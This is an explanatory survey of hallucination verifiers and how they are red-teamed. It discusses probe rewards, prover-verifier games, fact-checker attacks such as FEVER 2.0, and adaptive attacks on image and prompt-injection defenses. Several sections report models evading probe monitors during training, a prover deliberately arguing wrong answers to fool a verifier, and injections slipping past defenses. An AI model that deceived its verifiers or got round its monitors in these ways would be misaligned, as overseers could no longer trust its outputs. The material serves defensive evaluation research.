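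A length penalty such as the one in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) risks making a model leave out too much, because a precision score already gives it some reason to omit details it is unsure about. The paper's factuality score also uses a checklist of facts prepared in advance for each question, so a true statement about something the checklist doesn't cover should earn less than it would if checked by an open web search.

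### Rewarding internal signals

Checking every claim by web search is expensive, so some researchers instead compute the reward with probes on a model's activations. Prasad, Watts and colleagues did this with Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, in *Features as Rewards* (2026). They trained probes to reproduce the verdicts of a larger model that could search the web. When a probe flagged a detail in an answer, Gemma had to keep it, retract it or correct it, and other probes scored the retractions and corrections.

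The reward was the product of three scores, for legibility, for staying on topic and for the probe's verdict. If any score is near zero, the reward is too, so a high probe score can't compensate for an off-topic answer. The probes cost about one-ninetieth as much per rewarded correction as the search-based grader.

Prasad and colleagues report 58% fewer hallucinations in *Features as Rewards*, but most of the reduction came from retracting or correcting errors rather than from a more accurate model. A blog post by Goodfire, the company behind the study, attributes 10 points to the trained model's own first attempts and about 13 to retractions and corrections of individual errors. The other 35 come from inserting these corrections while the model is still writing, which helps it avoid building on a mistake. With the same monitoring and inline corrections, the untrained model already had roughly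 31% fewer hallucinations. Retractions also count as successes, so part of the improvement comes from withdrawing claims, not from making new correct ones.

Goodfire found that the probes still worked after training, about as well on the trained model's activations as on the original's. This may be partly because the probes read a frozen copy of the original model during training. Gemma could therefore earn a higher score only by changing its text, not its activations.

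Probes can stop working during training. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that models penalized by a probe first exploited its existing errors and later changed their internal representations so that the probe no longer caught them. But *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) found that a probe fixed before training could still extract useful information from models whose written verdicts had all become the same. The results may differ because researchers in the second study used the probe only to read the trained models and did not include its score in the reward.

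Even training unrelated to a probe can affect how well it works. *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026) examined models after ordinary fine-tuning that changes only a small number of parameters. Detectors based on consistency and confidence improved in almost every setting, while linear probes improved in some cases and got worse in others. An operator should therefore retest a probe after each model update.

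Someone who controls the model can also weaken a detector deliberately. Min, Pham and colleagues (2026) found in *CORVUS* that altering a model can make detectors that read its internal signals less effective, even when the answer text stays the same.

### Training the verifier against a deceptive prover

A weakness of all these rewards is that the model keeps learning while the verifier stays the same. A prover-verifier game trains both. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) summarizes a version for language models that Kirchner and colleagues developed in 2024. A "helpful" prover earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and a "sneaky" prover earns it for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, so each one it wrongly accepts becomes a training example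 for the next round.

The training is meant to leave the sneaky prover with no way to mislead the verifier and to teach the helpful prover to write solutions that are easy to check. But having to give simple explanations can make a model solve fewer problems. This loss of accuracy is known as the legibility tax.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid the legibility tax by separating solving from explaining. One model solves the problem, and a "translator" turns the solution into a proof that the verifier can check. A sneaky translator instead argues for a wrong answer. It receives the correct answer so that it knows which answer to avoid without solving the problem.

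The paper proves that, at the game's equilibrium, the honest translator is faithful to the solver and the verifier is complete and sound. Completeness means that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true statement, which limits false alarms. Soundness means that no prover can convince it of a false one, which limits misses. But the theorem applies to an equilibrium, and a real training run may stop well short of one. The game also needs questions with known answers, which are easier to find in math than in open-ended factual writing.

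A fixed language model used as the verifier has no such guarantee. *Trust but Verify* (2026) points out that the model may reject good arguments and accept flawed ones when a question is near the limit of what it can understand.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) measured how often such a verifier accepts a wrong answer when the prover deliberately argues for it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the correct answers to 198 difficult science questions and defended a wrong answer to each over up to 12 rounds. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model that wasn't told about the deception, had to decide whether to accept each answer. Haiku accepted 12 of the wrong answers, or 6.1%. When the researchers also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and that its defense should stay convincing, Haiku accepted 18, or 9.1%. The difference of six answers could easily be due to chance.

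Sonnet only followed instructions and was not trained against this verifier, and the researchers note that testing two fixed strategies shows little about what every possible prover could achieve. Even without training, a prover that made ten independent attempts, each with a 9.1% chance of success, would get at least one wrong answer accepted 61% of the time, according to the selection formula.

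## How is a verifier red-teamed, and what does that achieve?

Red-teaming is adversarial testing done for a verifier's owner. The testers write a threat model, collect statements whose truth they know, plant errors of known types and reword the results in several ways. People then confirm the labels. The testers run the verifier, score it, repair it and test it again with attacks not used in the repair. A mistake at any step can make the verifier look better or worse than it is.

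Suppose an online shop lets sellers use a language model to write product descriptions, and a verifier checks each description against the manufacturer's manual. Testers might write a threat model in which a seller wants an exaggerated claim accepted, can change the wording but not the manual, sees only the shop's verdict, and can resubmit up to ten times. Testers often leave out such limits. Liu and colleagues found that research on attacking fact-checkers has no standard limit on how much an attacker may change, and no standard systems or measures, which makes results hard to compare.

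### Statements with known labels

Experts often mislabel claims, even in their own subjects. For *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited PhD-level specialists to check claims in AI-written research reports on their subjects. A quarter of the claims were hidden test items whose answers the researchers already knew. The experts labeled only 60.8% of these correctly. They did much better as auditors, when they compared an AI agent's reasoned objection with the existing label and decided which was stronger. After four rounds of auditing, accuracy on the hidden items reached 90.9%.

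Planting errors makes labeling easier. The tester changes a true statement, for example by turning a battery life of ten hours into twelve. As Huang and colleagues point out, someone then only has to confirm that the change introduced an error, which takes far less work than checking an unfamiliar claim. Recording the type of each error also shows which types the verifier misses.

A verifier might react to an edit rather than to the falsehood it introduces. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) guards against this by pairing planted faults with harmless edits. One test adds a sentence about an action an AI agent never took, and the matching control adds a sentence about an action it did take. A verifier that flags both has detected only that a sentence was added.

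Some errors are hard to plant. *OptArgus* (2026) lists 83 types of error that language models make when they turn a written problem into a mathematical optimization model. The researchers had 484 correct examples to alter, but they found clean ways to plant only 58 of the types, so a test built this way gives no information about the other 25. They reached their target of 30 cases per type for only 35 types.

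### Planted errors are usually easier to catch

*Mycelium* separates natural errors, which models make in ordinary use, from synthetic errors, which researchers insert. Some errors fall between the two because the model makes them itself, but under conditions chosen to provoke them, such as having to answer without the document it needs. A verifier that does well on synthetic errors may not do as well on natural ones.

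Three studies measured the difference. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) asked 12 models to review code for 42 hardware designs, once with a real bug made by a language model and once with a small planted change. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested a system that withholds doubtful answers to database questions. *DetailVerifyBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked models to mark the wrong words in long image captions.

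| Errors | Planted errors caught | Real errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs in hardware code, 12 models together | 98% | 94% |
| Wrong database answers | 70–90% (types that need a model judge) | 44% |
| Wrong spatial relations in captions, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62% | 13% |
| Misread text in captions, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87% | 37% |

The database figures exaggerate the gap because the system also withheld between a third and two-fifths of the correct answers before anyone altered them. Some planted errors therefore counted as caught even though the system would have withheld those answers without them. The caption figures are more convincing because they compare errors of the same type.

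Wang and colleagues found this gap even though they had tried to make the planted errors hard to detect. Their benchmark, published in April 2026, has 1,000 images with captions averaging more than 200 words. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the captions and people corrected them, which produced a record of the real errors and a clean version of each caption. A second model, the injector, then planted errors in the clean captions by changing details such as colors, numbers and positions.

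The injector couldn't see the image, so some of its changes were implausible enough for a reader to spot from the caption alone. The researchers had GPT-5.2 read each altered caption without the image and mark anything suspicious. They deleted the errors GPT-5.2 found and told the injector which ones had failed and why, so that it could try again. After two rounds, the surviving errors were mostly ones a verifier could find only by looking at the image.

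The loop made the test harder. GPT-5.2's F1, now measured with the image available, fell from 0.63 to 0.48 after one round and to 0.43 after two, and did not change after a third. GPT-5.2 had also done the filtering, which could have lowered its score, but the F1 of a smaller model that had no part in the filtering fell by almost as much, from 0.57 to 0.39.

A planted error may still differ from a real one, even if a reader can't spot it from the text alone. Wang and colleagues suggest that planted errors are isolated changes to an otherwise sound text, while real errors depend on how the model generated the whole caption. Another possible reason for the difference is that the models being tested misread the same parts of an image as the model that wrote the caption.

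### Rewording the statements and checking the labels

The testers then reword each false statement using several families of attack, such as making the wording vague, adding true sentences or substituting names. The reworded statement must still be false and readable. Testers can choose better families if they first study the verifier's ordinary mistakes.

Chen, Liu and Qiu (2021), in *Are Factuality Checkers Reliable?*, red-teamed six checkers that compare summaries with news articles. They read 140 mistakes made by FactCC, the checker that did best on most of their test sets. In 31% of these mistakes, FactCC rejected a summary only because it left out a detail. Another 17% involved different names for the same person, and 12% involved replaced verbs, adjectives or nouns. The researchers then wrote rules that automatically produced four kinds of test by swapping words for their opposites,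 editing numbers, replacing names, and removing phrases without making the sentence false.

Automatic rules also mislabel some examples. When Chen, Liu and Qiu checked 50 examples of each kind, 90% to 98% had the correct label. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a perfect verifier will appear to fail on 10% of the test. Wrong labels accounted for about 10% of FactCC's 140 apparent mistakes.

Label errors can change how verifiers rank. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, ran four language models on 1,749 items from 14 fact-checking benchmarks. They examined 344 items on which a model's verdict differed from the label and three model judges rated the model's reasoning as sound. Of these, 117 had wrong labels, 159 were ambiguous, and only 68 were model errors. After the researchers corrected the labels and removed the ambiguous items, MiniCheck, a small specialized verifier,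 fell from second place to fifth.

Rechecking labels only where a verifier disagreed with them is unfair to its competitors, because nobody checks the wrong labels it agreed with. Seo and colleagues therefore excluded from the ranking the four models they had used to find bad labels.

A few faulty test items can make a model appear to have a blind spot that it doesn't have. In *RTLReviewBench*, most models seemed to miss 30% to 50% of the bugs from one source. All of these apparent misses came from three faulty items. On the remaining items from that source, nine of the 12 models missed nothing.

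### Running the verifier and scoring the results

Testers should run the same version of the verifier that the owner uses, with the same threshold, and include the unmodified statements for comparison. Before the FEVER 2.0 contest described below, Thorne and Vlachos tried their rule-based attack on six fact-checking systems. The systems failed on an average of 63% of the reworded claims, but they also failed on 45% of a sample of unmodified claims, so the attack accounts for only about 17 percentage points of the failure rate.

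The scoring rules also need care. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* counts a missing verdict as an error on both faulty and harmless items. For the shop, though, a missing verdict on a false description would do no harm if a person then reviewed the description. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) planted five errors in each of 30 documents and counted any other problem that a reviewer reported as a false alarm. A reviewer therefore lost points for finding a real defect that was already in the document.

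Testers often report the average result for each attack family, but an attacker can choose whichever version works on a particular statement. Per-item worst-case scoring counts a false statement as missed if the verifier accepts any version of it. If Mᵢⱼ is 1 when the verifier accepts version j of false statement i, and 0 otherwise, the worst-case miss rate for N statements is

(1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ Mᵢⱼ.

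Suppose the shop tests 200 false statements and rewords each one using five attack families.

| What counts as a miss | Statements accepted | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified statement accepted | 10 of 200 | 5% |
| Version from one given family accepted | at most 30 of 200 | at most 15% |
| Version from any of the five families accepted | 70 of 200 | 35% |

The average over families can't exceed 15%, but a seller who tries all five versions can get 35% of the statements accepted. The 35% can't be calculated from the family totals alone. If each family got 30 statements accepted, the number of distinct statements accepted could range from 30, if they were the same for every family, to 150, if none overlapped.

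The shop's threat model allows ten submissions, so the relevant figure is 35%. It would be 15% or less for a seller who gets one attempt and doesn't know which version will work.

Worst-case scoring can exaggerate the effect of an attack in two ways. As with the persuasion techniques, it tends to pick out mislabeled versions, so someone should recheck the accepted versions of all 70 statements. It also accumulates chance errors, because a model judge may give different verdicts on identical text. A judge that accepts false statements 5% of the time on each independent run will, by the selection formula, accept 23% of them at least once in five runs, even if the wording never changes. Submitting each unmodified statement five times shows how much of the 35% comes from chance.

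The testers also have to reword true statements in the same ways. Otherwise a verifier that rejects everything would get a perfect score.

### The FEVER 2.0 contest

The first organized exercise of this kind for automated fact-checkers was a three-phase contest in 2019, described in *The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2019). Builders submitted systems that search Wikipedia and label a claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. Breakers then wrote claims to mislead those systems, and fixers tried to repair the systems.

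The eight systems were three new ones, the four best from the previous contest, and a baseline. Each breaker could submit up to 1,000 new claims, divided equally among the three labels. While preparing, breakers could test 50 claims twice a day but saw only each system's overall score. The organizers checked the submitted claims, gave half to the fixers and kept the other half for testing.

A system earned credit for a supported or refuted claim only if it chose the right label and also found a complete set of evidence. The share of claims that earned credit is the system's FEVER score, f. An attack's potency is

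c × (1 − average f),

where c is the share of the breaker's claims that are grammatical and correctly labeled, and the average covers all the systems. If 80% of a breaker's claims are valid and the systems score 0.35 on them on average, the potency is 0.8 × 0.65 = 0.52. Without the factor c, a breaker could gain by submitting nonsense.

The factor changed the ranking. Dividing each published potency by the share of valid claims gives the average failure rate on valid claims.

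| Breaker | Valid claims | Average failure rate | Potency |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMLab | 84.8% | 78.8% | 66.8% |
| CUNLP | 81.4% | 68.5% | 55.8% |
| NbAuzDrLqg | 64.7% | 79.6% | 51.5% |
| Rule-based baseline | 82.3% | 60.3% | 49.7% |

NbAuzDrLqg's valid claims were slightly harder than TMLab's, but more than a third of its claims were invalid, which put it behind CUNLP.

Potency counts rejected true claims and missing evidence as well as misses, so it is not a miss rate. In one of TMLab's attacks, which rewrote Wikipedia sentences using words from other texts, every system scored zero. Yet the systems chose the right label 43% of the time, and in those cases they failed only to find the right evidence.

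The organizers also measured each system's resilience, its average FEVER score across the attacks, with more weight for breakers whose claims were more often valid. A system called Papelo came seventh of eight on ordinary claims but had the highest resilience, 37.3%. Thorne and Vlachos had found earlier that Papelo mostly answered "not enough information" when claims were reworded, an answer that needs no evidence. With the three labels equally common, a system that always gave this answer would score about 33%, higher than five of the eight systems. Papelo may therefore have ranked first more because it defaulted to this answer than because it reasoned better.

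### Repairing the verifier and testing it again

Only one team, CUNLP, entered the repair phase of FEVER 2.0. It had also been a breaker, and the claims it wrote often required combining facts from several pages or calculating with dates. According to *DeSePtion* (2020), the team's own paper, systems failed on 98% of the supported and refuted claims that required both. CUNLP then improved its system's search across pages and added rules for date arithmetic. The system's resilience rose from 32.9% to 36.6%, and its score on ordinary claims rose by 1.7 points.

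The claims the organizers held back were new to CUNLP, but they came from the same breakers as the released half, and some came from CUNLP itself. The test therefore shows that the repair worked on new examples of known attacks, but it gives little information about untried attacks.

Chen, Liu and Qiu got a much larger improvement. They retrained FactCC on part of its original data, with and without 34,912 examples produced by their four rules. The table shows the accuracy of each version on one collection of summaries and on the tests they made from it.

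| Test | Share of true claims | Original FactCC | Retrained without new examples | Retrained with new examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified summaries | 88% | 86% | 88% | 88% |
| Words swapped for opposites | 0% | 13% | 9% | 80% |
| Numbers edited | 20% | 55% | 52% | 87% |
| Names replaced | 27% | 87% | 82% | 87% |
| Phrases removed | 100% | 75% | 86% | 97% |

FactCC's accuracy fell from 86% on unmodified summaries to 13% on summaries with swapped words, but this fall doesn't measure the effect of the swaps alone, because the two tests also contain different proportions of true claims. A checker that accepted every claim would score 88% on the unmodified summaries, slightly more than FactCC, and 0% on the swapped ones. FactCC did miss 87% of the false claims created by the swaps. To tell how much harder the swaps made its task, the researchers would have needed to compare that figure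 with its miss rate on unmodified false claims.

The repair raised detection of swapped words from 9% to 80% without lowering accuracy on ordinary summaries. On summaries from a different news source, detection rose from 47% to 81%. But the researchers trained and tested with the same four rules, so the checker could have learned to recognize what those rules produce.

Testers can check for this by leaving one attack family out of the repair. The shop could retrain its verifier on four of its five families, test it on the fifth, and repeat until it has held out each family once. If misses fell from 30 to 5 in the four training families but only from 30 to 28 in the fifth, the verifier would have learned the attacks and not the underlying task. The repaired reward judge Master-RM had a milder version of this problem with new empty responses. Dubanowska and colleagues similarly recommend that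 developers tune hallucination detectors on one dataset and test them on another.

Training on planted errors can help a verifier detect real ones, although the evidence is limited. *HalluPeer* (2026) trained Qwen3-32B on scientific peer reviews with planted hallucinations, then tested it on 1,161 real reviews, 20 of which contained a hallucination. The trained model caught all 20 and wrongly flagged 252 other reviews. Before training, it had caught 19 and wrongly flagged 337. Still, only 7% of the trained model's flags were correct. Claude Opus 4.7, given only instructions, caught 17 and wrongly flagged three.

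### What the owner learns

A single valid test case in which the verifier accepts a false statement proves that the verifier can fail. Its owner can then start on a repair without first collecting a representative sample.

Planted errors can also help an owner choose between verifiers. In *DetailVerifyBench*, models that did well on planted errors generally did well on real ones, with a rank correlation of 0.86 for F1. But Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which both had an F1 of 0.07 on real errors, had very different scores on planted errors, at 0.09 and 0.45 respectively.

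Rankings of attack families deserve more caution because the samples are often small. In FEVER 2.0, claims that combined several pages with dates were among the hardest, with an average FEVER score of 8%, but the analysis included only 24 of them.

Confirmed failures also make good regression tests, which the owner reruns after every update to check that old problems haven't returned. The labels may need updating as well. Huang and colleagues keep numbered versions of their benchmark and let a verifier challenge a label by submitting evidence, which an auditor reviews before scoring.

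Red-teaming doesn't measure how often the verifier fails in real use. The shop can't use its 5%, 15% or 35% to predict how many false descriptions will get through next month, because the testers chose the 200 statements and the five attacks. That number depends on which falsehoods sellers submit and how many sellers try to mislead the verifier. Even a test with no misses puts an upper bound on the miss rate only for statements selected in the same way.

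The results also depend on what the testers think to try. In FEVER 2.0, the team NbAuzDrLqg wrote claims that required comparing the sizes of geographic regions, and all eight systems scored zero on them. Neither of the other two qualifying teams tried that attack, so a contest without NbAuzDrLqg would have missed the weakness. Using several independent teams makes missed weaknesses less likely, but it can't show that none remain.

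## Why is it harder to test against an adversary who knows the design?

An adversary who knows how a verifier works can look for attacks its testers didn't try. In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Security engineers call this Kerckhoffs's principle. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) apply it to machine learning in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, where they say that anyone testing a defense should assume the adversary knows exactly how it works.

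A verifier's design is hard to keep secret. Developers build many verifiers from published methods and open models, so an outsider can guess much of the design, and employees or contractors may know the rest. An owner can't replace a leaked design as easily as a leaked password. Attackers can also learn about a verifier from its verdicts. Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues note in *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) that attackers who see only an image classifier's final decisions can, with enough queries, do as well as attackers with full access.

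Kerckhoffs's principle means that the owner shouldn't count on secrecy when deciding whether the verifier is safe to use, but it doesn't require the owner to publish the design.

### What secrecy is still worth

Some secrets make attacks harder. Carlini and colleagues allow a defense to keep a secret if the owner can easily replace it and an adversary can't work it out by querying the system. A cipher's key meets both conditions.

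A verifier's threshold is easy to change but also easy to find. Suppose an online shop flags descriptions whose suspicion score is above a secret threshold between 0 and 1. If the shop uses a public model, a seller can compute the scores privately and halve the threshold's possible range with each submission. Seven submissions are enough to find the threshold to within 0.01. But the shop allows only ten, so finding the threshold uses up most of the seller's attempts, and the shop can change it at any time.

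A new random choice that the verifier makes for each submission can meet both conditions. Suppose the shop has five model judges and a seller has a false description that misleads only one of them. If the shop always used that judge, the description would pass every time. If it picks a judge at random, the description passes 20% of the time. Over ten submissions, the chance that it passes at least once is 89%, so random choice helps much more when the shop also limits resubmissions. Random choice doesn't help if the description misleads all five judges.

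Developers can easily overestimate how much randomness protects an image classifier. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined a defense that randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it. The developers' own strongest attack left the classifier 32.8% accurate, and they dismissed an attack over a larger range of random choices as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues instead searched for changes to the image that worked on average across the random choices. Accuracy fell to zero, even when an attack had to work ten times out of ten to count as successful. The attacker had to know the range of possible choices but not which one the defense would make.

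Keeping test items secret stops developers from tuning the verifier to the test, which would inflate its results, but it doesn't make the verifier harder to mislead.

### Who moves second

In a static test, the testers fix the attack inputs before anyone builds or repairs the verifier. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs the inputs after the owner has finalized the verifier, using knowledge of how it works. Only the threat model limits what an adaptive attacker may do. Some researchers also call an attack adaptive if the attacker knows nothing about the design but keeps revising the input in response to the system's behavior.

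The order matters because developers choose designs that do well against the attacks they know. Suppose the shop has to choose between two verifiers and can test them only with an old attack. The table shows their miss rates on that attack and on one that a seller develops later.

| | Old attack, used in the test | New attack, developed afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier A | 2% | 60% |
| Verifier B | 10% | 15% |

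The static test favors Verifier A. But a seller who acts after the shop has chosen its verifier will use the new attack, and A then misses four times as many false descriptions as B. The test measured the old attack correctly but led the shop to buy the worse verifier.

More generally, let A₀ be the set of attacks in a static test and A the set of all attacks that the threat model allows. For any verifier v,

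max over a in A₀ of m(v, a) ≤ max over a in A of m(v, a),

where m(v, a) is the miss rate of v under attack a. The inequality holds because A₀ is part of A. The gap between the two sides can be large, and a static test gives no information about its size. An adaptive test can narrow the gap but not necessarily close it, because the testers may not find the best attack in A.

An attack is adaptive only against the version of the verifier it was designed for. Once the owner repairs the verifier, the same attack becomes a static test of the new version. In FEVER 2.0, for example, the breakers wrote their claims before CUNLP repaired its system, so the final scores came from a static test of the repaired system. Athalye and colleagues recommend designing a new attack against the final version, and they compare it to evaluating a model on its test data.

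### Defenses for image classifiers

Researchers learned the difference between static and adaptive testing mainly from image classifiers. An adversarial example is a picture with changes that a person would hardly notice but that make the classifier give the wrong answer. Most attackers find these changes by following the gradient, which shows how changing each pixel would affect the classifier's error.

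Athalye and colleagues studied nine defenses from ICLR 2018, a leading conference, that were meant to withstand attackers with full access. Seven of them removed the gradient, randomized it or otherwise made it useless, so standard attacks couldn't find the adversarial examples that still existed. By approximating the gradients, the researchers defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

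One of the six changed how the classifier represented the brightness of each pixel. Its developers combined this with adversarial training (training a model on adversarial examples) and reported 80% accuracy under their own attack, but accuracy was 30% under the new one. Adversarial training alone gave about 50%, so changing the pixel representation had weakened the classifier while making it look much stronger. The two remaining defenses also used adversarial training, and the new attacks did not disprove their developers' claims.

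Carlini and colleagues turned this experience into guidelines in 2019. They wrote that testing against attackers who ignore the defense has "very limited utility", because any serious defense should pass. Testing with random inputs is also limited. If a system fails on one in a billion inputs, a million random trials have only about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an adversary can search for one directly.

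The guidelines also address attacks that fail because the tester made a mistake. One check is to give the attacker more freedom and see whether the success rate rises, eventually to 100%. A verifier's testers could likewise let their search turn false statements into true ones. Accepting a true statement wouldn't count as a miss, but if the search still can't get most statements accepted, it is probably broken, or the verifier rejects nearly everything.

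By 2020, most developers were trying adaptive attacks on their own defenses, but their results were still too optimistic. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked 13 recent defenses, nearly all of which their developers had already tested this way. They reduced the accuracy of all 13 below what the developers had reported, although not always to zero. Their attacks used no new techniques and were usually simpler than the developers' own.

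One of the 13 defenses resembles a hallucination verifier because it can reject a doubtful input. A classifier names the object in a picture, and a separate detector for that type of object accepts or rejects the answer. The developers had attacked the complete system, and Tramèr and colleagues at first expected it to withstand further attacks. But the developers' attack was partly aimed at detectors for other types of object, when it only had to mislead the one that would check the classifier's answer. A better-aimed attack cut accuracy from 30% to 11%, with the system set to wrongly reject 5% of normal images.

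The developers of a defense may be the wrong people to attack it, because they have spent months making it work and can easily conclude that it is strong when their attack was weak. Another cause of weak testing, according to Tramèr and colleagues, is that developers often reused an attack that had defeated an earlier defense without redesigning it for the new one.

### Can AI agents design the attacks?

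Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". No single strategy worked on all 13 defenses, because each had its own weak point. AutoAttack, the best automated tool at the time, was tried on four of them. On two, it only partly succeeded where the researchers' own attacks succeeded completely. It couldn't be applied directly to defenses that reject inputs. The researchers also argued that, for any given attack, somebody can build a weak defense that stops it. So no fixed collection of attacks can certify a defense.

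This argument is still correct that an attack has to suit the particular defense, but it is no longer true that only people can tailor the attack.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gave AI agents the paper and code for an image defense and asked them to write a program that defeats it. The benchmark includes 51 implementations from real research projects and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. In the final version of the paper (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), the best combination of agents defeated 87% of the simplified defenses and 37% of the real ones. Claude Opus 4 alone defeated 30% of the real defenses, compared with 13% for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although the two did about equally well on the simplified ones. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these rates probably understate what agents can do in late 2026.

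AI agents can also invent attacks. In 2023, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues automated adjusting the settings of a known attack, but called inventing a new kind "intractable to automate yet". *Claudini* (2026) describes AI agents that developed attacks on language models by repeatedly proposing and testing changes. Their attacks outperformed more than 30 existing methods and also worked on other models. *Claudini* argues that any new defense should at least withstand such agents.

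A successful automated attack is as informative as a person's, but a failed one is weaker evidence because another agent, or a person with a better idea, might succeed.

Adversarial testing is harder to automate for hallucination verifiers than for image classifiers. In the image benchmark, a program can check each success, because a tiny change to the pixels doesn't turn a cat into a dog. But rewording a false claim can make it true, as Cen and colleagues found, and an agent rewarded for every changed verdict would learn to produce rewordings that do this. Testers can automate the search, but they still need a reliable way to check the labels, and people have to audit at least a sample.

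### Evidence from prompt-injection defenses

Recent comparisons of static and adaptive tests on text come mostly from a neighboring field, defense against indirect prompt injection. In this attack, somebody hides instructions in emails, web pages or other material written by strangers so that an AI agent reading it carries them out. The defenses discussed here don't check whether statements are true, so their failure rates aren't miss rates for hallucination verifiers.

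*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's tests of eight defenses on Gemini 2.0. The researchers first optimized three automated attacks against a model with no defense and tried the results on each defended model. They then optimized the attacks against the defended models themselves. This second, adaptive version did at least as well as the first in 16 of the 24 combinations of defense and attack.

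In the other eight combinations, the adaptive version did worse. Shi and colleagues suspect that those defenses gave the search poor feedback without removing the underlying weakness, much as the image defenses had hidden their gradients. Testers should run both versions and report the higher success rate, because an attacker can use either one and a failed adaptive attack could make a weak defense look strong.

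*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven defenses on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Averaged across the defenses, the most effective static attack against each one succeeded 21.7% of the time, and the most effective adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time. Some defenses with low static rates had rates as high as 50% under adaptive attack. The average gap was 20.1 percentage points on Qwen3-4B and 11.5 on a second model.

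Part of this gap comes from how the researchers chose the cases. They ran the static attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive ones on only 40, a "vulnerable subset" they selected to save computation. A 50% success rate therefore means 20 successes on cases that were probably easier than average to attack. Running the static attacks on the same 40 cases would have given a fairer comparison.

The study also introduces a new defense, which kept the success rate of each of six adaptive attacks below 10%, or at most three successes in 40 cases. This is a good result, but the defense's own developers ran the test, and Tramèr and colleagues' experience suggests waiting for somebody else to try to break it.

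*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) automated the whole process. A language model proposes an injection, receives only its success rate, and uses that to write the next one. The model is told the general types of defense in use but not which one it faces. PIGuard, a classifier that screens text for injections, blocked every static attack on an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, but the adaptive attacks succeeded 28% of the time, even though PIGuard's identity was kept secret from the attacker.

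Five of the ten defenses had kept the success rate of static attacks close to zero on that agent, but adaptive attacks got past four of them. The exception was Progent, which limits what the agent is allowed to do and so doesn't have to recognize an injection. A good static result can therefore be correct, but the static test alone couldn't have distinguished Progent from the other four.

### How far the lesson carries over to verifiers

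The argument about who moves second applies to any system that somebody wants to mislead, including a verifier. PIGuard, like a verifier, reads text that an attacker may have written and decides whether to accept it. He and colleagues argue that such defenses learn what known attacks look like, so a reworded attack can evade them. Verifiers can depend on surface features too, like the metrics that gave higher scores to empty sentences.

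The effect may not be the same size for verifiers. Someone writing an injection can use any text that makes the agent act, whereas someone attacking a verifier has to keep the false statement intact and readable. This restriction rules out many attacks and should make the effect smaller. A verifier may also consult evidence that the attacker can't change, such as an official register. But a developer who trains a model against a verifier makes far more attempts than most human attackers could.

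Direct evidence on verifiers is limited but consistent with this. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) attacked model judges with an evolutionary search, which keeps and varies the most successful inputs. The search succeeded 73.8% of the time against the most vulnerable judge, the small model Gemma-3-4B. A committee of seven different models reduced this to 19.3%, which shows that an attack on one model doesn't necessarily mislead several. A search directed at the whole committee would be a harder test than one directed at a single member.

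In Leite and colleagues' study, an attacker who could choose the most damaging of 15 persuasion techniques for each claim also did far better than one who picked at random. Together, these results make it likely that static tests underestimate how often an informed attacker can mislead a verifier. They don't support a general correction, such as doubling the static miss rate.

### How repeated use wears out a test set

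Developers also adapt to the test. If they repeatedly adjust a verifier and retest it on the same items, they gradually fit it to those items, even without seeing them, and the score rises faster than the verifier improves.

Suppose a test set has n = 10,000 items and a developer uses it to measure the accuracy of k = 1,000 verifiers, all fixed in advance. If the items are a random sample, the chance that any of the measurements is off by more than t is at most

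2k·exp(−2nt²).

For t = 0.023, or 2.3 percentage points, this is about 5%. Ignoring constants, the largest error grows as √(ln k / n), which here is about 0.03. Because of the logarithm, reuse adds little error. Going from 1,000 verifiers to a million would increase this figure only to about 0.04.

The calculation no longer works if the developer uses earlier scores to decide what to test next. Even if the developer learned only whether the score had improved after each test, there would be 2ᵏ possible sequences of results, each of which could lead to a different verifier. The bound then has to cover about 2ᵏ verifiers instead of k. Since ln 2ᵏ is proportional to k, the possible error grows as √(k / n) and is about 0.3 in this example.

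*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) showed that a simple strategy can produce errors on this scale. In a variation on its example, a developer submits 1,000 verifiers that label every item true or false at random. Each has a real accuracy of 50%, but its test score typically differs from that by about half a percentage point by chance. The developer reverses all the labels of any verifier that scored below 50%, then combines the 1,000 by majority vote. The combination scores about 60% on the same test items but is still right only half the time on new ones.

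Here the developer used the earlier scores only once, at the end, and never saw a correct label. Few developers would do this on purpose, and ordinary tuning usually does less damage. But a developer who keeps every change that raises the score and drops every one that lowers it follows a similar procedure.

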